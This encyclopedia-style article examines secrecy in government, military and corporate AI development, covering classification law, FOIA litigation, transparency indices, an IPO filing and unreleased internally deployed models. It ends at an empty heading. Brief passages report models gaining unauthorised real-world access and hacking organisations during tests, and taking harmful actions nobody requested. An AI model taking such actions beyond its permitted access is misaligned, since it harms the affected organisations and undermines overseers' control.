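# Secrecy in government, military and corporate development of advanced AI

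## Kinds of secrecy and whom they exclude

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before their developers release them. Some large AI companies have read it, but the public is not allowed to. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had not yet published the text, and at the end of October the White House refused a formal request for it.

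Secrecy in AI development is the deliberate withholding of information about AI systems by the companies, armed forces and government agencies that build or use them. It matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A small number of companies build these models, including the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and governments test them, buy them and use them for military purposes. Companies have reason to hide their methods from competitors and armies their capabilities from enemies, and either may also want to avoid embarrassment. The information withheld, the people excluded and the legal means of excluding them vary from case to case, so outsiders who ask for more openness are often asking for different things.

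### What there is to know about a model

A developer begins by buying or renting large numbers of specialised chips, housing them in data centres, and collecting data such as text, images and computer code. Large buildings and power lines are hard to hide, so outsiders can often estimate the size of a data centre, but they cannot tell which model its chips are working on. They have less evidence of where the data came from. During training, the developer runs the data through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It does this first to make the model predict the data well and later to make it follow instructions. At this stage the developer knows how much computation the training took and which methods worked. It also holds the weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

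The developer tests the model for ability and for dangers, such as skill at hacking. It could disclose the results, and it could also disclose which tests it ran, how long outside testers had and what it did not let them try. Meanwhile, employees may be using the model in their own work, for instance to write code for its successor. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without release to outsiders. Outsiders will not learn when such use began, what safeguards applied or whether anything went wrong unless the company tells them.

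Release makes a model much less secret, because anyone with access can question it and compare its answers with the company's claims. But some developers sell access over the internet and keep the weights secret, and although others publish the weights for download, neither practice reveals the training data. After release, users hold much of the missing information. A business may not reveal where it relies on a model. An armed force may withhold which model it has, what decisions the model informs and how often it errs. If the model runs on a closed military network, the developer may not know these things either.

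### Means of concealment

Classification legally restricts government information to people with clearance and a need to know. *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions. An official with the proper authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall into a category listed in the order, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The levels are Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The order forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

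The categories include weapons systems, cryptology, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security, so a great deal of AI work could qualify. But the order applies only to information that the government owns or controls. A company that trains a model with its own money, on its own machines, does not hold classified information under this order merely because the model is dangerous. An agency can, however, classify its own assessment of that model. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 similarly directs officials to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.

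Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not classified, but whose handling and release a law, regulation or government-wide policy restricts. A reader needs a lawful government purpose but no security clearance. Officials may also decline to publish information that has no marking. A White House spokesperson defended this practice in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, saying that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

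A company can claim business information as a trade secret if the information has value because it is not known. The claim needs no advance approval from an official, and the law protects the secret for as long as the company keeps it confidential. However, a competitor who makes the same discovery independently may use it freely. Non-disclosure agreements bind the people who sign them, such as employees, outside testers and customers, and some forbid signatories even to mention the agreement. A company can also leave its research unpublished, since there is generally no duty to publish.

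Not releasing a model differs from all of these kinds of secrecy because the company withholds the model itself but may discuss it at length. It can publish impressive test scores for a model that no outsider can try. Companies just as commonly do the opposite, selling a product openly while keeping its training a trade secret.

People often confuse technical opacity with secrecy, but they are separate problems. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody writes down the rules the weights embody. A developer may therefore have every file and still be unable to explain why the model gave a certain answer. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* concedes that nobody yet knows exactly how large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, work. Disclosure helps only when the developer could answer the question if it wanted to. Otherwise, an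 answer requires further research, and a law that demands an explanation will produce guesswork. The two problems can coincide, as when secret institutions use AI. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this the "double black box", which is the subject of Patel (2025), *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*.

### Audiences

Public disclosure lets anyone read the information, but most disclosure is narrower. Legislators may receive closed briefings, and regulators may receive reports that they must keep confidential. An auditor may inspect a company's records under a non-disclosure agreement and publish only a conclusion. Officials with clearance see only the classified material their work requires, so they may know nothing of another programme in the same building. Allied governments depend on sharing agreements for access. Secrecy is usually meant to exclude rival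 companies or states, but these rivals have spies, the other side's former employees and technical skill, and may end up knowing more than the citizens on whose behalf a government keeps the secret.

Access to the White House's AI framework was uneven. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, added that open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify, had largely missed the preview of the framework.

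| Audience | Access to the framework's details, August–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies in the process, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Open (Axios; Semafor) |
| Other AI companies, including most open-source developers | Closed (Axios; Stan) |
| Congress | Closed (TechRadar) |
| Allied governments outside the process | Closed (Axios) |
| Independent researchers and the public | Closed (Axios) |

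OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely with each other, and both had access that Congress lacked.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Everyone in the lower rows of that table at least knows that a framework exists. Pozen (2010) argues in *Deep Secrecy* that this knowledge makes a large difference. He takes the terms "shallow" and "deep" from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who applied them in 1988 to secrets between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but not what the boss said there, the secret is shallow; if she doesn't know the meeting took place, it is deep.

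Pozen needed a less binary distinction for governments, because a state has many officials and many kinds of outsider. He calls a government secret deep if a small group of similarly placed officials conceals its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does with the information. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding something from them and can roughly estimate what it is. He measures depth by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. He illustrates the second measure with a CIA assassination plan that a handful of Justice Department lawyers hear about. The lawyers barely increase the number of people who know, but their job is to enforce the law, and they may well try to stop the plan.

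Outsiders cannot contest a deep secret because they do not know it exists. A journalist does not know what to ask about, and a legislator does not know which programme to cut. Pozen argues that outsiders can still criticise a shallow secret, even if they are poorly informed, but that with a deep one citizens can rely only on the good faith of the secret-keepers. The secret-keepers also miss out on corrections, since nobody with relevant knowledge will come forward to offer them.

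Pozen does not think deep secrecy is always wrong. Some operations fail as soon as anyone suspects them, and an adversary can piece together damaging information from fragments that look harmless. But he objects that this defence leaves the secret-keepers to decide which outcomes are worth having. Shallow secrets can also be harmful, even though people know they exist. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon has drawn attention to ones that conceal illegal government conduct.

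When a company announces a powerful model but says it will not release it yet, the model is a shallow secret. Reporters can ask when it will come out, legislators can invite the company to testify, and researchers can estimate its abilities from the published scores, even if they cannot check them. Before the announcement, the model was a deep secret to most outsiders. If employees had already been using it for months, the announcement came too late, on Pozen's measure of timing, for outsiders to influence that use. Smaller facts about the announced project may also remain deep secrets, such as a testing accident that no outsider has reason to suspect. Pozen's moral argument applies less well to companies, because it rests partly on the duty that officials owe to citizens, and a private company owes the public no such general duty unless a law creates one.

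The United States has long had "black" military programmes, whose existence is itself classified. Whether an AI system unknown outside its military unit is a deep secret depends on how broadly one describes the secret. People know that armed forces are adopting AI, so learning that the military has an undisclosed AI system would surprise few people. Pozen therefore asks whether public knowledge gave people meaningful notice of the particular thing. Most citizens would expect the military to have software that forecasts demand for spare parts, but they might not expect a system that selects human targets without anyone's approval, which would then be a deep secret. If the US Department of Defense informed a few members of Congress, the system would move towards the middle of the scale, although ordinary citizens would know no more than before.

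### The Freedom of Information Act

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives any person a right, enforceable in court, to federal agency records. CSOSA's *FOIA*, a guide by a federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, lists nine exemptions and three exclusions for law-enforcement records. The requester describes the records, and the agency searches for them and either releases them or names the exemption it relies on. It must generally release any part that it can reasonably separate from exempt material. If the requester sues, the agency usually files a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, without revealing the contents.

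Exemption 1 covers classified material only if it is "in fact properly classified", according to the statutory text in TTB's *Nine Exemptions*. A judge can therefore examine whether the material meets the conditions of the classification order. Exemption 3 covers material protected by another statute, provided that the statute leaves the agency no discretion, sets particular criteria or refers to particular types of matter. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone and that is privileged or confidential, according to USITC's *What are the FOIA Exemptions?* A company's secrets can therefore stay secret after it gives them to an agency.

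An agency may claim several exemptions for the same page. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv Surveillance Accountability Inc v ODNI* (2025) covers a September 2025 case in which the office that heads US intelligence relied on both Exemption 1 and Exemption 3. The court found that the main question under both was whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. Exemption 3 can leave a requester with less. In a 2026 ruling on export-control records, summarised by the legal news site FOIA Advisor, a court repeated its view that an agency need not separate out the releasable parts of records it properly withholds under that exemption.

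The suit over the White House framework involved all three exemptions. A nonprofit filed it on September 1, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the plaintiff. The most detailed account is *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that worked from the government's letter and index. The government withheld all 60 pages it found. For the seven-page framework, it cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, the last of which protects internal deliberations and legal advice. For 28 messages naming the "trusted partners" with early access to a model, it cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, saying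 the names came from confidential customer lists. The Exemption 3 claim rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that doesn't exactly match any of the three classification levels. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

Judges sometimes ask agencies for more detail about the records they withhold. In October 2026 a federal court considered the "data cards" that the tax authority's AI models use to select complex partnerships for audit. According to FOIA Advisor, the court accepted that an exemption for law-enforcement techniques applied, but found that the agency had not explained what the cards looked like, how many pages there were or how much of them it could release.

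An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI's Stonewalling over Payments* (2026), a litigant's press release, describes the FBI refusing in this way when asked for records of payments to social media companies. The Alliance could sue because it already suspected that the payments existed. But FOIA offers little help against a deep secret, because requesters have to describe the records they want, and only a broad or lucky request will reach a programme they have never heard of.

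The Act also applies only to federal agencies, not to Congress, the courts or private companies. It therefore does not cover an AI developer's training records, test results or internal messages unless the developer gives them to an agency, and even then Exemption 4 may protect them from disclosure.

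## What AI companies publish and what they withhold

Because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover a company's own files, outsiders depend mostly on what AI developers choose to publish. Developers publish a lot, including test scores, terms of use and long safety documents. They usually withhold the sources of their training data, how much computing power they used and how customers use the finished model.

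### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Leading developers used to disclose far more about their models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in plausible prose. Its researchers published a paper describing the model's design and size, 1.5 billion weights, but the company released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce false news stories, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and put out the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two master's students had built their own copy.

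OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out much more. It gave exam scores and described the dangers that testers had found, but omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the training method and how OpenAI had assembled the data. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. It sold access to GPT-4 immediately but set no date for explaining the model, whereas it had explained GPT-2 before releasing it. Because OpenAI gave its two reasons together, readers could not tell which details it was withholding for safety and which for competition.

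### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which tries to measure how much companies disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team hoped that a public ranking would push companies to disclose more and help policymakers write rules.

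The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. One indicator, for example, is whether the developer discloses the computation used in the final training run. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects. The researchers contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to write reports on their flagship models. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents and used an AI agent to search the same material for anything they had missed.

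Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion. The companies then received their provisional scores and could correct them or supply more information, which raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in October 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators and reported that the average had risen to 58 in May 2024. In December 2025 it fell to 40.69, which most accounts give as 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) singles out the drops in the scores of Meta and the French developer Mistral.

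| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Midjourney | not scored | not scored | 14 |

Elsewhere, Wan and colleagues give 2025 figures of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the figures in the table are consistent with their published average.

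Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter. They earned 15% of the available points for this, compared with 25% for data on usage, 26% for computing power and 29% for the model's impact. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM said its Granite model cost $10 million. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

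Twelve companies published results on their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model trained on the questions may score well from memory. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

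Publishing a model's weights does not answer these questions. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba all offered their flagship models for download, yet they scored in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), summarising a Stanford survey, reports that developers released most notable models of 2025 without their training code.

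### How far to trust the fall

The drop from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers rewrote the index for 2025, adding 55 indicators, altering 36 and keeping only nine unchanged. They also made several indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically optimised the model for.

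The companies scored also changed, which accounts for most of the fall in the overall average. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49 in the later one, down only five or six points. The four newcomers averaged less than 22, while the developers that dropped out had averaged more than 60.

How the team gathers information also affects the scores. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because a company can publish new facts in its report. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral was among those that stopped, which may account for some of its 37-point fall. Anthropic also stopped and lost only five points, though its staff discussed the scoring with the researchers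 at length.

Some companies nevertheless stopped disclosing particular facts, a real decline that stricter scoring cannot explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its computation, its energy use and the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), in 2024, but gave none of these figures a year later. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025, and only IBM and Writer improved.

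A company earns a point on the index by disclosing something, but the researchers do not check whether the disclosure is true. They also give every point equal weight, so a list of software updates counts as much as the amount of computation used in training. A company can earn some points by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, although a low score does show that outsiders have little information.

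The scores are also dated, because they cover the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which these companies have since replaced several times. No newer edition seems to have appeared. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented the third edition as current in mid-October 2026.

### Commercial reasons for secrecy

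Companies explained to the index's researchers why they withheld information, some in more detail than others. Anthropic gave the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google acknowledged not disclosing 30 items and gave specific reasons for some of them.

Google's main concern about disclosing computing power was that rivals could infer its approach from the amount of computation and the number of weights, combined with a description of the architecture and data. This is plausible, since good training methods are expensive to discover and much cheaper to copy. IBM disclosed all 34 items about the resources behind its model, but this does not refute Google's argument, because a $10 million model has few secrets that a frontier developer would want. However, the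 argument covers only part of what companies withhold. A competitor would learn little about training methods from evidence that a company's safeguards work, yet only three of the 13 companies published such evidence.

Companies also withhold information to limit their legal liability. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for training models on their work without permission, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case. A company that lists its data sources may give evidence to future plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about abilities because an admitted risk can help an injured customer in court. These are good reasons for the company, but they give the public no reason to accept the secrecy. If a developer has used someone's work unlawfully, hiding it only prevents the owner from making a claim.

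Some companies cite practical obstacles to disclosure. One declined to take part in the index because its staff were too busy, and Google said that the industry had no standard method for reporting environmental effects. Google's point has some force, because figures calculated in different ways can mislead. But the researchers allowed four to six weeks for a report, and a developer must already know what it spent on chips and which data it bought. A company with a small staff might struggle to meet that deadline. Among the large companies, Google, Amazon and Meta submitted reports, while Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined.

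Companies also warn of misuse. Google argued that details of its data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful material where the company was likely to collect it. It added that technical details could help people reverse-engineer the model and find weaknesses. Publishing specific instructions for defeating a safeguard is dangerous while the model is in use, but many disclosures can be general enough to avoid this problem. Google and Anthropic both described their measures against theft of model weights in enough detail to earn the point, although an outsider might expect that subject to be among the most sensitive.

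Customer demand may matter as much as any of these reasons. The top three companies in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's legal and practical risks, so it has reason to ask about the data and testing before it buys. Ordinary chatbot users rarely ask about either. Yet one company declined to take part because, it said, this kind of transparency did not suit firms that sell to businesses.

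### Safety research that stays inside companies

The case for secrecy is weaker when research could make rival models safer, since the public benefits if every developer uses it. The 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees suggesting that companies keep some of this work to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work and should do more to share it. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. A former policy researcher there said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without a solution.

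Accounts differ. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said the company published most of its work relevant to extreme risks, though he acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Two Anthropic researchers described considerable freedom to publish, limited mainly by the effort it took and the danger of helping others build more capable models.

The post cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* article, which reported that Google DeepMind had a formal policy of embargoing "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months and requiring researchers to persuade several members of staff before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or reflect poorly on its Gemini models. The embargo applied to strategic research in general, so it does not show how much safety work the company held back.

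This evidence shows that some safety research stays private, but not how much of it is important. The witnesses are few, some are anonymous, and only the companies could count the unpublished projects. The post suggests that ordinary causes probably explain most of them. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and many useful improvements are too small or too dependent on earlier work to seem worth a paper. Publishing some findings would also help people attack models already in use. The post's closest evidence of deliberate hoarding is a 2025 interview study in which people working on self-driving cars described safety data as a source of competitive advantage. But car makers cannot sell a driverless car until it is acceptably safe, so safety data may be worth more to them than to chatbot makers.

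Developers can also share such work with each other without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. Sharing this information may prevent accidents, but independent researchers cannot examine the findings.

### From public to private channels

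The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations had published about the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* concludes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information into private exchanges.

They found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, and that the leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing usage data, with no general decline. In the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues had likewise praised Anthropic for publishing an analysis of a million conversations, though they found that most companies disclosed little about usage. The larger gaps are in information about harm. Companies report child sexual abuse material that people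 generate with AI or upload to it, but the public does not know how common other misuse is or how often serious incidents occur.

Private disclosure lets a company give a regulator or a trusted tester details that it would never publish, and warn competitors of an attack without teaching the method to everyone else. But the recipients may miss something that an outside specialist would notice, and the public cannot tell whether they acted on what they learned. The shift to private disclosure also makes secrecy harder to measure, because an index of public documents will record a company as having disclosed nothing even if it has told an agency everything.

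### What a stock-market listing reveals

Securities law, by contrast, requires disclosure. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission and disclose whatever a reasonable investor would consider important. It can first submit a draft confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had done so, and investors could not read the document until October 26.

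Anthropic's IPO filing contained facts that the company had not given the Transparency Index, which in 2025 scored it zero on all nine indicators for computing power. The filing showed that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), less than a third of that went on serving customers, and an estimated $5.9 billion or more went on training, research and internal use. The filing also named suppliers and gave the terms of contracts worth roughly $800 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) called the filing the clearest view yet of how companies pay for frontier models.

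Investors can sue over an important risk that a prospectus omits, so a company has reason to admit there to problems that it might otherwise play down. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) counts 88 risk factors. In the first, Anthropic concedes that its models have taken harmful actions that nobody requested. The company also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also admitted delaying the training of a powerful new model because of security concerns.

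A long list of risks can still leave readers with a poor sense of which ones matter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly and understated it, partly to sound like a normal business.

Anthropic's filing at first omitted several figures. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the confidential drafts and the first public version, and that an amendment on November 2 put the total at $895.4 billion. Neither National Law Review nor Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of hiding bad results, since a company needs time after a quarter ends to prepare its accounts. Other omissions look deliberate. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, notes that Anthropic did not name the five customers that supplied about a quarter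 of its revenue. The company also did not disclose how it divides its computing power between training, research and customers, or what share runs on each type of chip.

The filing has these limits because its purpose is to protect people who buy shares. Investors need to know how much a company spends on computing, but a researcher who wants to estimate a model's abilities would rather know how much computation went into that model. Investors care about training data mainly because it can lead to lawsuits. Listing also reveals more about some companies than others. OpenAI has submitted its own draft filing confidentially but postponed its listing until 2027, so the public has no comparable account of its finances. Google has published accounts for years, but they combine its AI spending with that of a much larger business.

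Some of Anthropic's new figures concern work that outsiders cannot observe. Mint reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September 2026. An investor cannot tell from that figure alone whether employees were using models that customers could also buy.

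## AI systems used inside companies before release

In the autumn of 2026, some Anthropic employees were using AI models that the company had not released. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had staff at the company from August 12 to October 29 to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They learned of three unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. Rodriguez describes all three as better than any model the public had seen in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI).

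### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be operational, meaning that it performs tasks and generates value rather than still being under construction.

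A research checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, can be in development or internally deployed, depending on how it is used. A researcher who loads the checkpoint to see whether its test scores have risen is still developing the model. If her colleagues use the same copy to fix bugs in their own software, the company has deployed it internally, even though training continues. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes Anthropic's account of a similar case, involving Claude Opus 4.6. Late in training, the company gave staff several snapshots "for provisional internal use and evaluation", and a growing number of staff used them. Deployment had no single start date, so a rule that required a safety test "before internal deployment" would need to specify a number of users or a type of task.

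The clearest case of internal deployment is an unreleased model that writes the company's code. Employees also use models that are on sale, but may use them differently from customers. Kwon and Casper note that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. Developers may also let an internal system change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Such a version counts as internally deployed because only the company has it, and people who have used the public version know little about how it behaves.

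Definitions differ on whether a model is still internal when the company shares it with a few chosen partners. Pistillo reports that Meta reserves the term for models available only to its own personnel, while another definition allows a few outside experts. It seems reasonable to distinguish between outsiders who test a model for the company and outsiders who use it for their own purposes. A contractor testing for dangerous abilities is doing part of the developer's work, so the model is still internal. A bank that runs the model on its own software is a customer, so the model has had a limited release, even if the bank signed a non-disclosure agreement.

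Kwon and Casper point out that internal use of AI systems produces none of the complaints, outside tests and news reports that follow a release, and that laws vary in how much they cover internal use.

### Evidence for an internal-public gap

The internal-public gap is the difference, in capability or time, between a company's best internal model and the best one the public can use. The gap predates the current generation of models. Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was available internally for six months before its release in March 2023. They also cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

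In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It released GPT-5 in early August, but not the mathematics model. At the end of August, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an article by the researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, said that the public would have to wait months for it. Outsiders knew of the model only because OpenAI had publicised its score. They learned that it was better at mathematics than the product OpenAI was selling, but not whether it was better at anything else.

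Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. O'Neill and Ghaffary write in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic strictly limited the release because it considered the model so powerful and potentially dangerous. Outsiders learned about the model's abilities from a long document Anthropic published on its testing, and only selected partners could compare that document with the model. The later Mythos 5 was still available only to a limited number of approved partners at the end of July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*.

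On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Outsiders received the model's work as well as its scores, so mathematicians could check the arguments line by line, but they could not give the model problems of their own.

The companies chose to disclose each of these cases, and companies tend to publicise impressive results, so the cases prove that gaps exist but are a poor guide to their usual size. METR's evidence is better because Anthropic shared test scores for the models it had built, including unannounced ones. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR published its findings on November 5. Anthropic therefore had a model better than any public one for at least three months, and perhaps longer if employees had used earlier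 snapshots.

Leaving out the internal models also makes progress look slower. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had earlier estimated that its progress had sped up to about 1.7 times the former rate, and that the estimate rose to about 1.9 with the newer internal models. In his view, someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump, with no change in the underlying rate.

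### How much difference a few months make

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If an internal model is *g* months ahead of the public one, and the length doubles every *d* months, the internal model can do tasks 2^(*g*/*d*) times as long. For a six-month gap, the factor is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, so if the best public model managed ten-hour tasks, the internal one would manage tasks of about 32 hours. For a two-month gap, the factor is about 1.5, and the internal model would manage tasks of about 15 hours.

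The result also depends on the doubling time. Acharya and Delaney used seven months in 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original chart.

| Gap | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
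| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

This calculation assumes that internal models follow the trend METR found among public ones, and that the trend stays steady throughout the gap. It also assumes that employees and customers give their models the same computing power. Employees probably use more, since a developer can allow its own staff far more, so the real difference may be larger. The factor of 3.2 refers to the length of tasks that the model fails half the time, mostly software tasks with checkable answers. It doesn't mean that the model does 3.2 times as much useful work. The underlying measurements are also imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points to one model whose estimated horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, a much wider spread than anything in the table.

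Several commentators think people exaggerate how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Mythos was not far off the trend on a broader index of abilities, and that a 50% success rate is little evidence of reliability. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also reported outside estimates that put Mythos on trend, but noted that Anthropic's own version of the index made this less clear. If these estimates are right, a withheld model is roughly what the public would expect to get a few months later. Competition also shortens the wait, because a company that holds a model back for long gives up revenue. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 18.

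Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is much messier than METR's tasks, and that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter jobs. OpenAI's figures support him on the length of jobs. In *Research acceleration*, its November 2026 report, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Months earlier, Marcus had described METR's chart as reaching sixteen hours.

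Shorter tasks do not necessarily mean a smaller gap between public and internal models, because messy work may hold both back equally. The rate of improvement matters more. In March, OpenAI's agents had completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, but by October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long. Taken at face value, this implies a doubling time of less than seven months, so internal models six months ahead of public ones would still handle tasks at least 1.8 times as long. However, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) relays the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and Naam finds much slower growth when he requires 80% success.

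### The argument of *AI Behind Closed Doors*

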